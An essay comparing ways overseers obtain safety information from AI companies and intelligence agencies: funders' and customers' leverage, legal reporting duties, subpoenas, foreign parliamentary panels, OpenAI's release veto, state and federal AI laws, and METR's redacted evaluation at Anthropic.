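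Court cases have cost AI companies large sums. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors. It paid the first $450 million in August 2026 and must pay another $450 million by September 2027, or sooner if it raises money in a way the settlement covers. But $1.5 billion is about 1% of Anthropic's cash, so a shareholder would probably not give up a faster product launch to avoid a similar bill.

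Funders' losses from liability are also limited. Shareholders can lose what they invested but normally don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. If a company worth $1 trillion caused an accident that did $2 trillion of damage, its shareholders would bear at most half. The larger the possible disaster, the smaller the share of the damage that concerns them as investors, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to prevent the worst outcomes.

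#### Insurance

An insurer's interests suit oversight better than a shareholder's, because it collects a premium whether the company grows quickly or slowly and pays when something goes wrong. It can ask questions before selling a policy and at each renewal, and a customer that conceals important facts may lose its cover. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American insurer founded in 1866, built its business around inspecting the boilers it insured. A lender could require an AI company to carry this kind of insurance, and the insurer's engineers would then read the safety reports that the lender couldn't interpret.

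Insurers know little about how often advanced AI will cause large losses, and they may exclude the most serious risks or cap their payments at a fraction of the possible damage. An insurer with a $500 million cap has no financial reason to distinguish between an accident that costs $1 billion and one that costs $1 trillion. A company with tens of billions in cash can go without insurance if an insurer's questions become too intrusive, unless a lender or the law requires the company to be insured.

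#### Long-term shareholders

Pension funds and other investors that own shares in thousands of companies might accept slower growth at one company to avoid an AI accident that damaged the whole economy, because such an accident would reduce the value of everything they held. They also expect to own their shares for decades. Of the three groups, their interests are closest to those of a public overseer.

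Investors are often in a weak position because they have nothing to withhold. A fund that buys shares on the stock exchange pays the previous owner, and the company receives none of the money. Funds that track an index must buy whatever is in it. At Anthropic, their votes will rarely decide the outcome, since the founders' company will hold a majority on most general matters. Rijo found that two of the charities that own shares have irrevocably given Dario Amodei the right to vote their shares, although charities might seem natural allies of the company's mission.

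Long-term investors have more leverage when a company sells new shares or bonds directly to them. A group of pension funds could then ask for the safety covenant before paying. They would have to ask when the company needed the money, and several large funds would have to make the same request, or the company could raise the money from those that didn't.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

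Customers can also attach conditions to their money, and in 2026 a very large customer, the Pentagon, wanted fewer restrictions on Claude. The Pentagon was using Claude, but Anthropic did not allow the model to launch autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Anthropic publicly refused both uses on February 26. President Trump told the federal government to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, as reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

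Anthropic sued rather than change its rules. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's actions, and in August ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. AllMind notes that the government's separate designation under another law was still before an appeals court in Washington in early September.

Anthropic did not give in to the pressure, partly because it had other customers. Its Pentagon contract, awarded in 2025, was worth up to $200 million. By its own figures, Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $14 billion a year in February 2026 and $47 billion in May. It could afford to lose the contract. The supply chain designation was a greater threat, because it could have discouraged other companies that sell to the military from using Claude. This went beyond the government withholding its own money, and it led to the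 court case.

The Pentagon could also turn to another supplier. Altman said publicly that OpenAI supported Anthropic's limits while negotiating privately for the same work, and OpenAI soon had a deal. A company that loses a contract because it keeps a safety rule may therefore see a competitor take the work, and a company with less money than Anthropic might have given up the rule.

A customer could use the same kind of pressure to get safety information. Banks and hospitals can ask for test results before they buy a model, although few are large enough to insist. The cloud companies are in a much stronger position. Their marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. If they required a quarterly safety report from every model maker they listed, Anthropic would find it much harder to refuse them than it did the Pentagon.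 But the cloud companies would have to be willing to stop selling a popular model, and lose their share of the income, if the report did not arrive.

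## Access by legal right compared with access won by withholding money

Tax inspectors do not fund the businesses they audit, but they can usually see the books because the law gives them that right and punishes people who refuse. The main AI bills now in Congress rest on the same idea. On this view, overseers need a legal right to information and a penalty large enough to deter refusal, and they should stop looking for money to withhold.

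American intelligence agencies are a good first test of this, since the law has required them to inform Congress for more than 45 years.

### The duty to keep Congress informed

In January 1978 President Carter ordered agency heads to keep both intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant activities still being planned. Congress put the duty into law in the authorization act for fiscal 1981, according to the Congressional Research Service. Agencies must give the committees information they request, and must report illegal activities and significant failures without being asked. If a covert action is too urgent for advance notice, the President must tell the committees afterwards "in a timely fashion".

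This duty covers more than a fence, which applies only to what its drafters thought to name. If the agencies had followed the duty fully, overseers would not have had to learn about the National Reconnaissance Office's surplus from newspapers. But officials decide what counts as significant, and the statute requires them to have due regard for protecting sensitive sources and methods. The statute sets no penalty for telling the committees too little.

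At the 2007 hearing where Lee Hamilton recommended withholding money, Jay Rockefeller said that the White House and the agencies had for years withheld documents his committee requested, "even unclassified documents". "It legally is ours to understand, and they have ignored it," he said, according to the transcript published by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. The need to protect secrets can't explain withholding unclassified documents, so his account is strong evidence against relying only on a legal duty to share information.

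Rockefeller only partly agreed with Hamilton, who blamed the committee's weakness mainly on its lack of control over appropriations. Rockefeller thought the larger problem was an unwilling administration, because his committee could settle its differences with other committees but not with an administration that did not want to settle. He also said that the committee had obtained legal reviews of the CIA's secret detention programme after years of asking and an unhappy exchange.

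Congress has made the duty harder to evade by also giving it to someone with less reason to hide problems. Since 1989 the CIA has had a Senate-confirmed inspector general, who must keep the committees informed of significant problems and report to them twice a year. The committees therefore have a second source if the CIA's director tells them too little.

### Subpoenas and delayed confirmations

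If an agency refuses a request, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents. Defying one is a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it has long declined to prosecute officials who withhold information on a President's orders. The House can sue instead, but lawsuits are slow. Its Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not question him until June 2021, after the President he had served had left office.

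Subpoenas should work better on AI companies than on intelligence agencies. A company can't claim executive privilege, commercial secrecy is not a legal ground for refusing Congress, and an executive who defies a subpoena risks up to a year in prison. Steve Bannon, who had left government years earlier, served four months for defying a House committee. The Justice Department still decides whether to prosecute, so an executive with friends in the administration has less to fear.

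The Senate can also delay confirming the President's nominees. In 2013 members of the Intelligence Committee used John Brennan's nomination as CIA director to obtain Justice Department opinions on killing American citizens abroad who had joined terrorist groups. Ron Wyden, a committee member, had been asking for them for more than a year. The Obama administration let the committee see some of the opinions around the time of Brennan's hearing in February, and the rest before the committee voted in March.

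That is a clearer success than any of the public fences. It worked much as a fence should, because the committee was withholding something the administration wanted. But once the Senate confirmed Brennan, the committee had nothing left to withhold. The committee has even less leverage over a President who is content with acting officials.

### Britain's committee and Germany's two panels

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee examines the spending of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ but has no control over their budgets. Under a 2013 law, the heads of these agencies must give it the information it requests unless a minister blocks disclosure on grounds such as national security. In 2018 the committee ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees early because the government would not let it question some of the officers involved. It published its complaint but had no other way to penalize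 the government for refusing.

The committee itself depended on the government for money. The Cabinet Office, whose intelligence work the committee oversees, funded the committee's staff. In May 2025 the committee's chairman, Lord Beamish, warned that it might have to close for lack of resources. The committee said that a deputy prime minister in the previous government had agreed to an emergency increase, but that officials had not put it into effect.

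Parliament has another way to obtain documents without withholding money. On February 4, 2026, the House of Commons passed a motion called a humble address, which required the government to produce papers about Lord Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington. The government published two batches, in March and June. In a November letter to Beamish, Little (2026), the senior official at the Cabinet Office, wrote that officials were preparing more documents now that the police no longer objected to their release. If officials think any of these need redactions to protect national security or international relations, they will refer them to the committee. This lets a committee with no budget power examine material the government wants to redact. But a humble address must win a vote in the Commons, where the government normally has a majority.

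Legal duties also fail when officials lie. In July 2026 the British government announced plans to tighten oversight of MI5 after a report found that it had misled courts about a neo-Nazi informant, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026). The courts had far more power to punish MI5 than the committee did, but they learned the truth because a BBC journalist had kept records of conversations with an MI5 officer.

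Germany gives access and budget control to separate parliamentary panels. The Parliamentary Oversight Panel can demand files from the intelligence agencies, question their staff and visit their premises. The government may refuse on limited grounds, such as protecting a source, but must give reasons. Two-thirds of the panel's members can take the dispute to the Constitutional Court. A panel drawn from the budget committee of the Bundestag, the lower house, approves the agencies' secret budgets. Each panel sends representatives to the other's meetings, so those deciding the budgets can hear from those who have read the files.

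This looks better designed than the American system, but it has also missed important things. In 2015 Germans learned that their foreign intelligence service had for years used search terms supplied by the NSA, some aimed at European governments and companies. Neither panel had exposed this. Germany responded by giving the oversight panel a permanent commissioner with staff, which suggests that the panel had lacked people more than legal rights.

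### The attorneys general and OpenAI's release veto

The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has a right to information and can halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured this arrangement when they accepted the company's reorganisation in October 2025. The committee's chair observes board meetings and must receive the information regularly given to the board, as well as the safety information regularly given to the board's committees. OpenAI also had to give the Foundation at least two directors from outside the company's board within a year, and must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

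Managers can't overrule this committee the way a British minister can overrule the Intelligence and Security Committee. The attorneys general can investigate a charity and take it to court, so somebody outside OpenAI can defend the arrangement. The chair's right to information is the weak point because it depends on what the board receives. If managers keep a test result from the board, they can keep it from the chair without breaking that condition.

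At an AI company, the closest equivalent to a fence on funds is a veto over a model's release, because managers want to launch the model. But a company can use a model for its own research and programming long before selling it, and the veto puts less pressure on managers who already get much of what they want from that use.

Governments can block models too. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline, and they stayed offline until July 1. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026), a hostile account drawing on White House officials' comments to Axios, attributes the action to an old grudge Trump held. Whatever the motive, the episode shows that the government can take a leading model off the market within days. Without published conditions, a company facing such a block may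 have to guess what would satisfy the government, whereas an agency with fenced funds knows which report will release them.

### State laws in force and federal proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

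SB 53 entitles the state to particular reports but gives it no general right to inspect. Companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic earned that much about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. A company might still obey to avoid a public lawsuit, but it would not reveal something that could delay a major model just to avoid the fine.

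The federal proposals would go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | Status in early December 2026 | How overseers would learn about a model | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
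| Conditions on OpenAI | In force since October 2025 | Safety committee's chair observes the board and receives its papers | Committee can halt a release; attorneys general can sue |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Company's own reports and summaries | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models |
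| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Government could block release; liability for harm to third parties |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving overseers access by right. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which a veto over public releases would not achieve. The act would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. Emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the act's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

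The White House, through a body called the SI Force, has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays is in a weaker position than a government evaluator, unless someone other than the company sets the terms of access.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic has already given outsiders access by agreement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

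METR's access to Anthropic was unusually deep. It included data on training methods and compute, scores for internal models, and forecasts of a future model's results, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

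The agreement also let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is more than the public learns from a classified annex.

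METR criticized Anthropic even though its access depended on the company's consent. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and the company still gave METR access that summer. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the report it was reviewing, which Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares with the public one. Anthropic publicly put the acceleration below a factor of two, but its private central estimate was just under two and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR could tell the public about this difference only because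 it had read the private version.

This access has done little for other overseers. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. The company's head for Britain and Ireland refused a week later, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026). The same day Byrne asked for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that reasons against publishing the material do not justify keeping it from a committee (Byrne, 2026). Commons committees can formally demand papers, but the House has not fined anyone since 1666.

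The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress could subpoena the full report, and Mowshowitz agrees. Congress would have a better chance than Byrne of getting it. But a company that expects Congress to subpoena whatever an invited evaluator writes may invite fewer evaluators or show them less. A law that gave evaluators a permanent right of entry would avoid this problem, because the company could not keep them out.

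The Senate Intelligence Committee got access by agreement for its study of CIA interrogation, which began in 2009. The CIA let committee staff read more than six million pages at a CIA facility, without anyone having to threaten the agency's budget. But the agency controlled the computers, and in 2010 CIA personnel removed more than 900 documents or pages that they had already made available.

### Whether penalties can do the work of a fence

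People who prefer penalties can reasonably argue that fines affect companies differently from agencies. A court fine on the CIA would be pointless because it would only move public money from one part of the government to another. A fine on a company takes money from its shareholders, so it could work even though the company's overseers don't control its budget.

The design of the penalty matters at least as much as its size. Suppose a company expects to earn $20 million a day from a new model, but has a test result that would lead a regulator to demand 60 days of repairs, at a cost of $1.2 billion in lost earnings. If the only sanction for openly withholding the result is a single fine, the company will save money by paying it, whether the fine is $1 million or $1 billion. But if the model can't go on sale until the regulator has the result, each day of refusal costs the company $20 million.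 A fine of $25 million for every day of refusal would have a similar effect, since the total would exceed the cost of the repairs after 48 days.

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would work like a fence on funds, because the company would have to act first. The power to halt dangerous models is weaker on its own, because the government has to know enough to use it.

These sanctions do little about a test result that nobody outside the company knows about. A regulator could approve the model without noticing that anything was missing. Evaluators inside the company would help more than a larger fine, since they might see the test being run or hear about it from the people who ran it.

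Liability for accidents gives companies a reason to look for dangers themselves, and lawsuits can force disclosure. The public knows how often OpenAI's safety committee has asked for delays, for example, because the committee's chair testified in Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman. But a court usually gets such evidence long after the decisions were made. Employees who expect to see their messages in court may also write less down, which would leave every other overseer with fewer records to examine.

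A government that can block a model may be as reluctant to use that power as a committee is to suspend funding for a satellite. Customers will want the model, and officials may worry about falling behind China. The threat to block a model is more believable if the law makes waiting the default, because then nobody has to take the blame for starting the delay.

### A regular occasion to ask

Legal rights alone do not create a routine like the yearly budget review, in which committee staff can question any programme without first suspecting wrongdoing. The committees can also change their questions each year without passing a law, whereas a reporting statute continues to require whatever information its drafters thought important.

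METR's visit to Anthropic was not part of any such routine, and Anthropic can refuse another. SB 53 does create a routine, with summaries normally due every three months, but the company writes them, and the state is not deciding on anything the company wants when it receives them. OpenAI's safety committee is in a stronger position because managers need its clearance for each major model. This gives it a reason to ask questions several times a year, as long as OpenAI keeps releasing models.

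A legislature could build the same routine into law by making approvals expire. The company would have to apply again each year to keep operating its most capable models, and evaluators could ask new questions each time. US law already generally requires an on-site examination of each bank every 12 to 18 months, and the largest banks have examiners assigned to them all year. The examiners can see a bank's records and restrict its business, even though they don't control its budget.

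Examiners had identified many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it collapsed in March 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had not acted forcefully enough to make the bank fix them.
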